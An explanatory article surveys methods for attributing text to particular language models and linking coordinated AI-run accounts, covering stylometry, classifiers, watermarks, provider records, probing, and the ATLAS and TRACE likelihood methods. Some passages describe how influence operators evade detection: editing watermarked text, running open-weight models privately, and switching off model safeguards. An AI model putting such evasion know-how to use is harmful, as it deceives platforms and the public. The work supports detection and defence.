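# Attributing Text to Specific Language Models and Detecting Coordinated AI Personas

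## What does it mean to attribute a text to a model or an account to an operator?

Attributing machine-written text means using the text and its context to find out what produced it and who was behind it. The evidence can support a claim that a particular model produced a text, or a claim that a particular operator, meaning a person or an organisation, controls an account. Evidence about the model is often weak evidence about the operator, and sometimes no evidence at all. Platforms, universities, publishers and security researchers have reasons to attribute text because they deal with influence campaigns, machine-written coursework, sham books and automated attacks. Some of the methods are old, such as stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, which developed around disputes over human authors. Newer methods use language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, as measuring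 instruments.

OpenAI's report *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a case in which the accounts linked to ChatGPT were only some of those linked to the same operation. One set of accounts on X posted short comments and cartoons against American tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI could tell that ChatGPT had written comments for them because it could see the users who had asked for the text. Those users wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese and hid their location, and OpenAI banned them. Another set of accounts on X had been complaining since late 2025 that leaks of their ChatGPT data had harmed their lives. OpenAI found no sign that its models had written those complaints. But these accounts repeatedly amplified the tariff accounts, and once, within a few hours, accounts from both sets quoted the same post by an unrelated user. OpenAI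 judged that both sets probably belonged to one operation, but it could not establish which institution the operators worked for.

Someone who saw these posts on X, without access to OpenAI's user data, would first have to find out whether a person or a machine wrote them. If a machine did, they would need to identify the model family (the successive models that one developer sells under one name, such as GPT or Claude) and the version. They would also need to find out whether the accounts have one operator, and who it is. The leak accounts and the tariff accounts probably had the same operator but used different models. Far more often, accounts use the same model but have different operators. ChatGPT had over 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch (Mikros, 2025, *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*), so the fact that two accounts both post ChatGPT text is weak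 evidence that they share an operator.

### What each task asks

AI-text detection only classifies a text as written by a person or a machine, and even that distinction is not always clear. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, separate a document's ideas from its prose, since a person can write up a model's ideas and a model can polish a person's writing. One of their test collections labels any text that has passed through a model as AI prose, and its lightest edits change a median of 2% of the words. Pangram, a commercial detector, calls a text AI-assisted only above a certain amount of editing. Because the two definitions can give the same document different labels, the researchers did not score Pangram on model-edited text.

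Model attribution means identifying the model, or the model family, that produced a text. *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines the problem formally. There are $K$ candidate families $\mathcal{M}_1, \ldots, \mathcal{M}_K$, each a set of versions. Some model $M$ from one of these families produced the text $y$ under a condition $g$, which covers the prompt, the topic and any other input to the model. The task is to find the $k$ for which $M$ belongs to $\mathcal{M}_k$. This is difficult mostly because $g$ also shapes the text, and the investigator usually does not know $g$.

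It is much easier to identify the model family behind a text than the exact version. Desai and colleagues generated stories, news articles and op-eds with 34 models from 11 companies, then asked other models to identify who wrote each one without a list to choose from. Claude Fable 5.2 identified the right company for 99.8% of the texts by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, but it identified the exact model for only one of the 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. When the detector models got the version wrong, they usually named an older model from the same company. An investigator can therefore be nearly certain that a text came from a Claude model without knowing which one.

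Authorship verification tests whether two texts share an author, without necessarily identifying that author. For human writers, it assumes that each person has an idiolect, a set of distinctive language habits stable enough to recur across texts. With machine text, "author" can mean either the model that generated the text or the person who used the model. If two strangers each ask Claude for a restaurant review, the same model wrote both reviews, but a platform looking for fake reviewers needs to know that different people requested them. Conversely, an operator who changes models halfway through a campaign may produce texts in two styles.

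Account linking means determining whether two accounts have the same operator. The evidence can include writing, posting times, creation dates and a habit of reposting one another. In OpenAI's case, the link rested on behaviour rather than style. Fable 5.2 gave the right username for 31% of recent Reddit comments in Desai and colleagues' test, but a username identifies only an account, not the person who runs it. Computer security has a similar gap between identifying a tool and identifying its user. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) point out in *Say Shibboleth* that investigators of break-ins have long asked who was responsible, whereas the paper's method infers which model and harness carried out the attack. The harness is the software that feeds the model its instructions and executes its commands.

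### What the methods measure

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers train the model by having it predict the next token across an enormous body of writing.

The same machinery can run over a text that already exists, and this gives the likelihood: the probability that a given model assigns to a given text, token by token. Suppose model A gives the three tokens of a phrase the probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, while model B gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Multiplied together these come to 0.01 for A and 0.032 for B, so the phrase is 3.2 times as probable under B. Three tokens prove nothing, but small differences add up over several hundred. Because the products soon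 become vanishingly small, researchers add logarithms instead:

$$\log p(y) = \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Other methods train a classifier, a program that sorts texts into classes, on texts that already carry the right labels. Many classifiers work on embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a neural network computes so that similar texts get similar lists. That similarity may reflect something other than which model wrote the text. In *Who Wrote the Book?*, Shetty, Xu and colleagues (2026) had ten models write whole books. The books clustered by genre when the researchers plotted them by an ordinary embedding, but by the model that had written them when the researchers plotted them by how uncertain a small evaluator model was from one token to the next. A pattern of this kind, present in a model's ordinary output and different from other models' patterns, is called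 a fingerprint.

Two common practices, fine-tuning and distillation, make it less clear which model a fingerprint should identify. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on new data, which can change how it writes. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less computation, adds a small set of adjustable weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student may pick up the teacher's style, and Desai and colleagues think this may be why their three best detectors attributed nearly all texts by Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude.

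Stylometry, an older and simpler method, counts features of a text, above all frequent function words such as "the", "of" and "but". These words are common whatever the topic, and writers choose them without much thought, so they are hard to disguise. The best-known early success, with the disputed Federalist Papers, relied on them. The standard measure is Burrows's Delta. Suppose the texts in a collection use "of" 30 times per thousand words on average, with a standard deviation of 5. A disputed text with 36 is then 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. Candidate A, with 35, is 1.0 above it, and candidate B, with 24, is 1.2 below, so the disputed text differs from A by 0.2 and from B by 2.4. Delta averages these differences over a long list of common words, and the candidate with the smallest average is the closest match. When a model wrote the text, the counts reflect the model's habits,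 and much of what was peculiar to the person who typed the prompt is lost. Mikros makes the related point that model text tends towards the average of its training data and often lacks the irregularities linguists use to tell people apart.

### Candidates and error rates

Attribution is a closed-set problem when the investigator knows that the true source is among the candidates, and an open-set problem when it may be none of them. Ko and colleagues' main test is closed, with five families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama. A classifier built that way has to pick one of the five even for a text by a model outside the list, unless its designers add a "none of these" answer and a rule for when to give it. Attributing found text is nearly always an open-set problem. When Shetty and colleagues trained existing methods on nine models and tested them on books by a tenth, strong methods lost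 as much as 70% of their performance, even with plenty of training text.

An accuracy figure means little without the accuracy of random guessing for comparison. With five equally common families, a random guess is right 20% of the time. An adapted version of the detector Fast-DetectGPT scored 44% in Ko and colleagues' easiest setting, so it found a real signal but was still wrong more often than right. In Desai and colleagues' test, a random guess among the 11 companies is right about 9% of the time. The weakest detector there, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 11%, though it was not told which 11 companies to consider.

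Accuracy alone is not enough to evaluate a detector that gives yes-or-no answers. If 100 of 1,000 posts are machine-written and a detector flags 90 posts, 80 of them correctly, its accuracy is 97%, even though it misses 20 machine-written posts and wrongly flags 10 others.

| Measure | What it counts | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Posts of either kind that the detector sorts correctly | 970 of 1,000 (97%) |
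| False positive rate | Human posts that it wrongly flags | 10 of 900 (1.1%) |
| Precision | Flagged posts that really are machine-written | 80 of 90 (89%) |
| Recall | Machine-written posts that it flags | 80 of 100 (80%) |

If 100 of 1,000 posts are machine-written, a detector that flags nothing is 90% accurate but catches none of them. Precision also depends on how rare machine-written posts are. If only 10 of the 1,000 were machine-written, a detector that catches 80% of machine-written posts and wrongly flags 1.1% of human-written ones would raise about 11 false alarms for every 8 correct flags.

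Raising the threshold for flagging a text generally increases precision and lowers recall. When Desai and colleagues asked Fable 5.2 to name the person who wrote each of a set of recent public texts, it was right 27% of the time overall. It was right 87% of the time on the quarter of its answers where it stated at least 25% confidence. Those answers included about four-fifths of its correct attributions, so an investigator who ignored the rest would miss only about a fifth of them.

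AUC summarizes a method's performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that the method scores a random true case above a random false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. If three machine texts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and three human texts score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the machine text scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, and the AUC is 0.89. A method with a high AUC can still have poor recall at the very low false positive rates needed to support an accusation, so researchers often report recall at a fixed false positive rate such as 1%.

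### Watermarks, records and probing

A watermark can be better evidence of a text's source than style. It is a hidden statistical pattern that a provider adds by using a secret key to steer the choice between tokens that would serve almost equally well. Anyone with the key can test for it later. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that Anthropic marks text from Claude models launched in the European Union after 2 August 2026, wherever it offers those models. In a passage that Android Authority quotes, Anthropic explains that its key gives only the likelihood that Claude wrote part of a text and cannot show that a person or another model wrote it. A press release that a person drafted and Claude tidied may also carry the mark.

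Watermark detection also depends on the text being long and only lightly edited. OpenAI's detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a target false positive rate of 1%, but detection drops to 17% after 25% of the words are changed (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). The EU's voluntary code of practice asks for watermarks only on free-form text longer than 200 tokens, according to the law firm Freshfields, and a standard 280-character post on X is perhaps 70 tokens.

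The provider's usage records are better evidence where they exist. *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (2025) calls the complete history of prompts and responses the ledger and treats it as the ideal basis for attribution, so that only text in the ledger should trace back to the provider. OpenAI had such records in the tariff case, but outsiders do not, and no provider has them for a rival's model.

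The remaining alternative is to question the model. Pasquini and colleagues call it active fingerprinting when the investigator can submit queries and read the answers, and passive fingerprinting when the investigator sees only outputs to queries that someone else controls. Active methods can work with few or very short replies. LLMmap, an earlier tool, sends eight probes to an application and infers the model version from the replies, and *Forty Questions* (2026) identifies a model from one-word answers. Pasquini and colleagues' own method falls between active and passive. They cannot query an attacker's model directly, so they build decoy servers that require, for instance, a written change record before releasing fake credentials, and the attacking agent produces a writing sample while pursuing its own goal. With 15 candidate models, combining the text with the names that agents gave for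 themselves identified the right model about 90% of the time.

All of these fail against an operator who downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately. The operator controls the sampling software and can leave out the watermark, no company has a record of the exchange, and an investigator who finds the posts a month later has no access to the model to probe it. American officials described such campaigns to The New York Times, in a story that ChinaTechNews (2026) carried as *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps*. The officials said hundreds of agents running on freely available Chinese models opened fake accounts and filled them with political posts, in most cases after the operators had switched off the models' safeguards. Investigators of such accounts have little to work from besides the posts and the accounts' behaviour.

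## What makes one model's writing distinguishable from another's?

When the posts are the only evidence, a model's fingerprint may lie in their length and layout, punctuation, function words and grammar, word choice, openings, or the points they cover. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured how strong these habits are and then removed them one at a time.

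Researchers sent the same chat requests to five chatbots (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3) and collected 11,000 replies from each. They fine-tuned an embedding model on 10,000 replies per chatbot to identify which one wrote a given reply. On the remaining 1,000 per chatbot, it was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. When the choice was between only two chatbots, accuracy ranged from 97.2% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 to 99.9% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.

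All five models date from 2024, and newer ones have replaced them, so a phrase that helped identify ChatGPT then is poor evidence for recognizing a current GPT model. But Desai and colleagues could name the company behind 2026 models almost perfectly, which suggests that models remain distinguishable even as particular phrases change.

### What remains when parts of the text are missing

Sun and colleagues repeated the test on altered text, training a new classifier each time. If accuracy stays high, the missing part was not essential. They also ran the tests on base and instruction-trained versions of four smaller model families (Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral). A base model has been trained only to predict the next token. An instruction-trained model is a base model that has had further training, called post-training, to turn it into an assistant.

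| What the classifier received | Five chatbots | Four instruction-trained models | Four base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 97.1% | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Words in order, no punctuation or formatting | 95.1% | 93.8% | 75.4% |
| Words in random order | 88.9% | 88.9% | 68.3% |
| Formatting only, with a placeholder for the words | 73.1% | 77.7% | 38.5% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% | 38.6% | 38.9% |
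| Random guessing | 20% | 25% | 25% |

The chatbots can be told apart mostly by which words they use and how often. The classifier still got almost nine in ten texts right when their words were shuffled, which destroys grammar and argument. Even the function words differed, with Claude using "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less often than the other four. A far simpler classifier, based only on how often single words and pairs of words occurred, reached 85.5%. The phrases it relied on included "such as", "certainly" and "overall" for ChatGPT, and "according to" and "based on" for Claude.

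The classifier attributed about half of the chatbots' replies correctly from the first token alone, partly because ChatGPT so often began with a word like "certainly". Accuracy rose with more text and levelled off after about 256 tokens. Formatting was also distinctive. ChatGPT tended to bold the key point of each numbered item and add headings, while many of Claude's replies had neither.

Headings and words like "certainly" are the least useful signals for investigating a covert campaign, because anyone who pastes a reply into a social media post is likely to remove them. But models also differ in other ways. When Sun and colleagues told the four instruction-trained models to write plain text without formatting, accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 91.4%. When they asked for a single paragraph of at most 100 words, it was 93.0%.

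Content is harder to isolate. Sun and colleagues had a language model compare pairs of replies to the same request. It described ChatGPT's replies as detailed, with plenty of background, and Claude's as short and direct. These are one model's impressions, but a classifier trained on another model's one-paragraph summaries of the replies still reached 58% accuracy, so some of the fingerprint must lie in what a model includes.

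Sampling settings, which control how randomly the software draws each token, left much less of a trace. Sun and colleagues generated text from one Llama model with four common sampling methods and trained classifiers to tell them apart two at a time. The classifiers were 50% to 60% accurate, and guessing would give 50%. For five levels of temperature, the setting that makes the draw more or less random, accuracy was 38%, and guessing would give 20%. The researchers call that marginal, though it is nearly double the rate for guessing. Changing only the temperature probably does little to hide which model an operator is using.

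The gap between base and instruction-trained models, 87.3% against 96.3%, may not be due to instruction training alone, because the instruction-trained models answered chat requests while the base models continued passages of web text. Most of the gap also comes from one pair of base models, Llama and Qwen, which a classifier told apart only 81.7% of the time. It scored at least 95.7% on every other pair of base models.

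### Which signals carry the most information

In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) sorted the signals into groups and scored each group separately. They gave the same 799 prompts to one model from each of eight families: Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma, DeepSeek, Claude, Gemini and GPT. Some prompts were open-ended chat requests, and 200 came from a set they designed to cover explanation, advice, fiction, rewriting and synthesizing source notes. Their classifier was logistic regression, which gives every feature a weight for each candidate model and adds up the weighted features. They always tested it on prompts that were not in its training data.

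| Signal group | What it measures | Accuracy on unaltered text |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | 25 counts of length, layout, punctuation and repetition | 52% |
| Stylometric | Vocabulary variety, function words, sequences of parts of speech | 61% |
| Semantic | A general-purpose embedding of the whole reply | 66% |
| Lexical | Frequencies of words, word pairs and short strings of characters | 80% |
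| Combined | All four groups | 81% |
| Random guessing | One family in eight | 12.5% |

The 25 behavioural counts ignore almost everything a reply says, yet they are right four times as often as a guess. Adding them, the grammar features and the embedding to the word frequencies gained only about one point, because the word frequencies already contain most of the information in the other features.

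The best figure here is 81%, while Sun and colleagues reached 97%, and most of the gap seems to come from the method. Modarres and colleagues used the embedding unchanged, while Sun and colleagues adjusted theirs to the task with 10,000 replies per model. A fairer comparison is with Sun and colleagues' simple classifier on words and word pairs, which scored 85.5%, about five points above Modarres and colleagues' lexical result. Modarres and colleagues also had only about 640 training replies per model, and eight candidate models instead of five. Replacing logistic regression with a small neural network raised their combined score by less than a point, so using a simple final classifier was not the main limit.

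Some of their prompts also left the models little freedom. In a separate test, the researchers trained the classifier on the other prompts and tested it on the set they had designed. It correctly classified 95% of replies that gave arguments or advice, but only 36% of rewritten passages and 39% of syntheses of source notes. Models write more alike when a task fixes the content and much of the wording. Rewriting and synthesis made up a tenth of all the prompts, so they probably lowered the overall score by about five points. This matters to investigators because an operator may well ask a model to reword a prepared message.

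### Adding explicit style features to an embedding

A fine-tuned embedding is accurate but hard to explain, whereas an analyst can read a list of word counts. Lu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Synergizing Stylometrics with Semantics*, built a system called SSLA that uses both. One part computes 140 style features:

- Six describe the sentences: their length, the variety of the vocabulary, the shares of nouns and verbs, and how deeply and how far apart grammatically linked words sit.
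- Six measure drift under rewriting. Another model rewrites the text without changing its meaning, and SSLA compares the two versions. The idea is that machine text changes less than human text.
- The other 128 record grammatical patterns, each made of two words and the relation between them, such as a verb and its object.

The other part is RoBERTa, an older language model that Lu and colleagues fine-tuned to classify the text directly. Each part scores every candidate, and a final layer learns to weigh the two sets of scores.

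Lu and colleagues tested SSLA on three collections of text with seven possible sources (six language models and a human). They report macro-F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1 for each source and averages it over the sources. SSLA scored 0.945 on essays, 0.966 on Reuters news and 0.956 on the third collection.

The style features contributed little of this. RoBERTa alone averaged 0.935, against 0.956 for the full system, and most of the gain came on the essays. RoBERTa with only the grammatical patterns averaged 0.953, so the sentence measures and the rewriting step added almost nothing beyond that. On their own, the sentence and rewriting features averaged 0.513. The evidence for the style features is stronger on short texts. Below 50 tokens, SSLA stayed above 0.80 on the Reuters collection, while the best rival system fell below 0.30.

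In two texts that Lu and colleagues examined, SSLA's style features and RoBERTa disagreed, and the final layer followed RoBERTa both times. The first was a grim Pokémon story written by a person. The style features pointed to a human and RoBERTa pointed to the model StableLM, so the final layer was wrong. The second was a story by the model ChatGLM that began "Once upon a time". The style features pointed to ChatGPT and RoBERTa pointed to ChatGLM, so the final layer was right. A readable list of features therefore does not always explain the verdict. SSLA is also a closed-set method.

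### Can language models recognise one another's writing?

Language models have read a lot of text by other models, so they might be able to identify a text's source without special training. The results conflict. In *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025), ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, wrote texts of about 100 and 500 words. Each model then tried to pick the author of each text from a list of the ten. Accuracy was between 10% and 11% at both lengths, compared with 10% for guessing. The models named a GPT or Claude model in 94% of answers on the shorter texts and 98% on the longer ones, though those families had written only 40% of them. Their explanations often linked good writing with those two families. In one explanation, GPT-5 ruled itself out because it said OpenAI had not released GPT-5 yet.

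Most of the ten models, when asked only whether they had written a text, scored below the 90% they would have got by always answering "no". Earlier research was more favourable. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes an experiment in which the instruction-trained version of a small Llama 3 model could recognise its own text, while the base version did poorly.

Dietrich (2026), in *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, got much better results on a narrower task. Dietrich had Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Large write short analyses of political statements, then asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 in separate prompts which of the four had written each one. It was right 70% of the time without examples, where chance was 25%, and 99.6% of the time with 40 labelled examples in the prompt. Llama-3.3-70B, an older model, scored about 24% without examples. Dietrich also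 trained a small classifier, which reached a macro-F1 of 0.978 on analyses of statements it had not seen before.

The jump from 70% to 99.6% suggests that Claude could already tell the styles apart but did not know which name went with which style. Claude did better on Gemini's texts (97%) than on its own (79%), so its success on its own texts, which Dietrich reads as a possible sign of self-recognition, can be explained without a special ability to recognise itself. The task was also unusually easy, since all the texts had the same form and GPT-5.2 used the phrase "not verifiable as stated" almost every time.

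The choice of judging model makes a large difference, as it did in Desai and colleagues' test, so Bai and colleagues' result applies only to the ten 2025 models they studied. Their result also shows that failed attempts at attribution can look plausible, because the answers come with reasons and most name a famous model.

### Why the habits arise

Training data is the best-supported cause. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) collected text from similarly sized base models in six families. Their classifier identified the right family 85% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. Some of the distinguishing features look like remnants of web pages. The Japanese model Sarashina2 produced unusually many strings like "XXXX", which often replace private phone numbers or e-mail addresses. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint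 Propagation Through Training* (2024) supports the link by showing that a classifier trained only on the datasets could also identify which one a model had been trained on from the model's output.

Suzuki and colleagues then trained their own models on identical data. A classifier could still tell which of three model sizes had produced a text 56% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. When the three models were the same size and differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data, it was right 46% of the time. When only the starting weights differed, it was right 40% of the time. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) similarly reports that statistical tests could match trained models to their own random starting weights. Separate training runs therefore produce different writing, but the differences are small, and Suzuki and colleagues needed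 a million sample texts per model to measure them.

Post-training can remove or create a model's stylistic fingerprint. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the base versions of Llama and Gemma on the same ChatGPT dialogues, their classifier's accuracy in telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They also fine-tuned two copies of one Qwen base model, one on Llama's replies and the other on Gemma's, and a classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time. Because the researchers changed the data and held the rest fixed, this is strong evidence that post-training examples shape a model's style.

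Post-training also produces much of the general style that readers recognise as AI. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, had base models and their post-trained versions continue the same human-written openings at similar lengths. The detector Pangram flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' texts and 9.2% of the base models'. Nik Khah (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two small open families through each stage of training and found that their stories became more predictable. When scored by a model from the other family, the trained versions' stories were 7% to 9% less surprising per token in one case and about 25% less in the other. A style that assistants share helps to detect AI text but not to identify which assistant wrote it.

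OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one verbal habit to its origin in training. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%, mostly in metaphors. The optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", roughly 80 times the rate in other responses. OpenAI traced this to a reward signal, a score used in training to make some outputs more likely. The signal for the Nerdy personality had favoured outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76% of the datasets OpenAI checked.

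The habit then spread to responses without the Nerdy setting. According to OpenAI, a rewarded habit appears in more outputs, some of which become training data for the next round. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy setting, but it had already begun training when OpenAI found the cause, and the word became more common again in that model. OpenAI could check this against its own training records.

The role of human raters is less certain. Developers often ask people to choose between two answers and train the model towards the ones they prefer, so a slight preference for certain words could lead the model to overuse them. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) found evidence consistent with this but could not prove it. Its suggestion that hurried raters judge by individual words to save time is a conjecture. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested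 the role of raters more directly. They compared a Llama base model with its instruction-trained version, which used "nuanced" 51 times per million words, against 0.6 for the base model, and "underscore" 125 times, against 4. They then showed people pairs of abstracts, one with many such words and one with few. Raters chose the abstract with more of these words 52.4% of the time.

That preference is statistically significant but small, and Juzek and Ward had picked the pairs with the largest differences. They also discarded almost half of the possible ratings, mainly because participants failed attention checks. Their experiment makes the raters a plausible cause of the habit, but they did not test whether training amplifies so slight a preference enough to make a word 30 or 80 times as common.

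Distillation may also pass habits from one company's models to another's. When Sun and colleagues trained their classifier without any text by Grok and then gave it Grok's replies, it attributed 83% of them to ChatGPT. Grok's developer might have trained it on ChatGPT's output, directly or through web pages that contain it, or both companies might have given similar instructions to their human raters. The experiment doesn't show which of these explanations is correct.

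## How do likelihood methods decide which model wrote a text?

The classifiers described so far learn from labelled texts which features separate one candidate from another. In a likelihood method, the investigator instead uses a language model to represent each candidate, calculates the text's likelihood under each model, and picks the candidate whose model gives the highest likelihood.

The hard part is finding a model to represent each candidate, because outsiders cannot run GPT or Claude on their own computers and read off every probability, and they rarely know the prompt. Ko and colleagues' ATLAS method therefore trains an imitation of each model family. Shetty and colleagues' TRACE method scores every text with one small, unrelated model and compares the patterns in the scores. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari, 2025) uses the candidate's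 own probabilities, which makes it possible to prove limits on its tests' error rates.

### ATLAS: an imitation of each family

ATLAS starts from Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model with seven billion weights. Ko and colleagues freeze those weights, so that training never changes them, and add two small sets of numbers for each family. One is a prefix embedding, 3,584 numbers that the model processes before the text as if they were an extra token. The other is a LoRA update. Where the frozen model uses a weight matrix $W$, the version for family $k$ uses

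$$W_k = W + B_k A$$

All families share the matrix $A$, and each family $k$ has its own $B_k$. There are about 25 million trainable parameters, or 0.33% of the model.

Suppose the next training text is by Claude. The software switches on Claude's prefix and Claude's $B$, then adjusts them, along with $A$, to make that text slightly more probable. It does this by minimising the average negative log-probability per token:

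$$\mathcal{L}(y) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}, c_k)$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens and $c_k$ is the family's prefix and LoRA weights. The label only determines which family's weights to adjust, and training never rewards ATLAS for telling families apart. Ko and colleagues expect this to make it more reliable on unfamiliar text. A classifier can do well in training by using any cue that happens to separate the labels, including one that disappears when the topic changes, whereas a model trained to imitate Claude has to predict every token. The imitation also learns from texts that Claude wrote for many different prompts, so it does not need the prompt that produced the text being attributed.

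To attribute a text, ATLAS scores it once for each family, which gives every token one probability per family. The obvious next step is to average the log-probabilities and pick the family with the highest average. But a single token with an extreme probability can then decide the result. ATLAS therefore compares the families token by token and limits how much each token can count:

$$r_{k,t}^{(T)} = \prod_{j \neq k} \min\left(\frac{p(y_t \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}, c_k)}{p(y_t \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}, c_j)},\ 1\right)^{1/T}$$

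For token $t$, the formula divides family $k$'s probability by each rival's and replaces any ratio above 1 with 1. This is called clipping. A family gets a score of 1 if no rival gives the token a higher probability, and gains nothing extra for being far ahead. If it is far behind, its score falls towards 0 but no lower. The number $T$, called a temperature, softens the differences when it is large. ATLAS averages the scores over all tokens and four temperatures, and picks the family with the highest result:

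$$R_k = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{T \in \{1,2,4,8\}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} r_{k,t}^{(T)}$$

In the following example, with invented probabilities, the plain average and the clipped score disagree.

| Token | Probability under A | Probability under B | A's clipped score ($T=1$) | B's clipped score ($T=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.5 |
| mayor | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.5 |
| thanked | 0.06 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.5 |
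| Okafor | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| yesterday | 0.12 | 0.06 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average | −3.47 (of the logs) | −3.11 (of the logs) | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The plain average favours B. Family A gives four of the five tokens twice the probability that B does, a combined factor of 16, but B gives "Okafor" 100 times the probability that A does. The whole text is therefore 6.25 times as probable under B. With clipping at $T=1$, "Okafor" can lower A's score by at most one token's worth, so the clipped average favours A.

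The scores are closer at the other temperatures. A leads by 0.82 to 0.77 at $T=2$, but B leads by 0.87 to 0.86 at $T=4$ and by 0.93 to 0.91 at $T=8$. Averaged over the four temperatures, A scores 0.85 and B scores 0.79, so ATLAS picks A. A very small $T$ would turn the method into a vote in which each token counts for the family that gives it the highest probability. With two families, a very large $T$ gives the same decision as the plain average.

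Clipping is the right choice only if "Okafor" is misleading. If the models in family B really do favour that name, the token is strong evidence and clipping discards much of it. If B's training texts merely happened to mention an Okafor, clipping limits the effect of a coincidence. The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that when the probabilities are exact, no rule for choosing between two sources beats one that compares the total likelihoods. ATLAS, however, has only approximate probabilities, and they go out of date when a company releases a new model.

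Ko and colleagues measured the effect of clipping by training ATLAS on 10,000 texts from each of five families and then testing it on later versions of the same families. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Version of ATLAS | Later model versions | Later versions and new topics |
|---|---|---|
| All families share $B$, plain average | 76.1% | 66.1% |
| Each family has its own $B$, plain average | 78.2% | 67.0% |
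| Each family has its own $B$, clipped score | 82.8% | 72.1% |

Clipping added 4.55 points on later model versions and 5.12 points when the topics changed too. Giving each family its own $B$ added 2.18 and 0.84 points in the same two tests. On the model versions used in training, the three variants were within 0.7 points of one another, whether or not the topics were new. This fits the idea that clipping mainly protects against outdated imitations.

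ATLAS does not need a very large base model or a huge collection of texts. Replacing its base model of seven billion weights with one of half a billion lowered its score by 1.3 points on familiar versions and topics and by 4.5 points on later versions. With only 1,000 training texts per family, ATLAS was still right 98.7% of the time on familiar versions and topics. Its main restriction is that it can only choose among the families it was trained on. Ko and colleagues leave to future work the problem of adding a new family without retraining the whole system.

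### TRACE: patterns from one token to the next

Shetty and colleagues designed TRACE for whole books. It does not imitate any candidate. Instead, the smallest version of GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, serves as the evaluator for every text. At each token, TRACE records either a rank or an entropy. The rank is the token's position in the evaluator's list of predictions, where 1 is the most probable. The entropy measures how spread out the evaluator's predictions are:

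$$e_i = -\sum_{v} p_i(v) \log p_i(v)$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and $p_i(v)$ is the probability the evaluator assigns to $v$ at position $i$. Entropy is near zero when one token is almost certain and high when many are about equally probable.

TRACE then pairs each token's rank with the next token's rank. If four tokens in a row have ranks 1, 3, 1 and 40, the pairs are (1, 3), (3, 1) and (1, 40). TRACE counts these pairs in a table, with the earlier token's rank on one axis and the later token's on the other. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so the full table would have about 2.5 billion cells, nearly all of them empty. TRACE therefore sorts the ranks into 50 groups, which reduces the table to 2,500 cells. Entropy is continuous, so for that variant TRACE smooths the pairs into a density map on a 50 by 50 grid.

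These tables contain information that an average would lose. Suppose that in two nine-token texts the evaluator finds five tokens predictable (P) and four surprising (S). One text runs PSPSPSPSP and the other PPPPPSSSS. The share of surprising tokens is the same in both, but the pairs are very different:

| Pair | PSPSPSPSP | PPPPPSSSS |
|---|---|---|
| P then P | 0 | 4 |
| P then S | 4 | 1 |
| S then P | 4 | 0 |
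| S then S | 0 | 3 |

TRACE can compare two tables by their Jensen-Shannon distance. It first divides each table by its total, so that the cells add up to 1. Calling the results $f$ and $g$ and their average $m$, the distance is

$$JS(f,g) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D(f \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D(g \,\|\, m)}, \qquad D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

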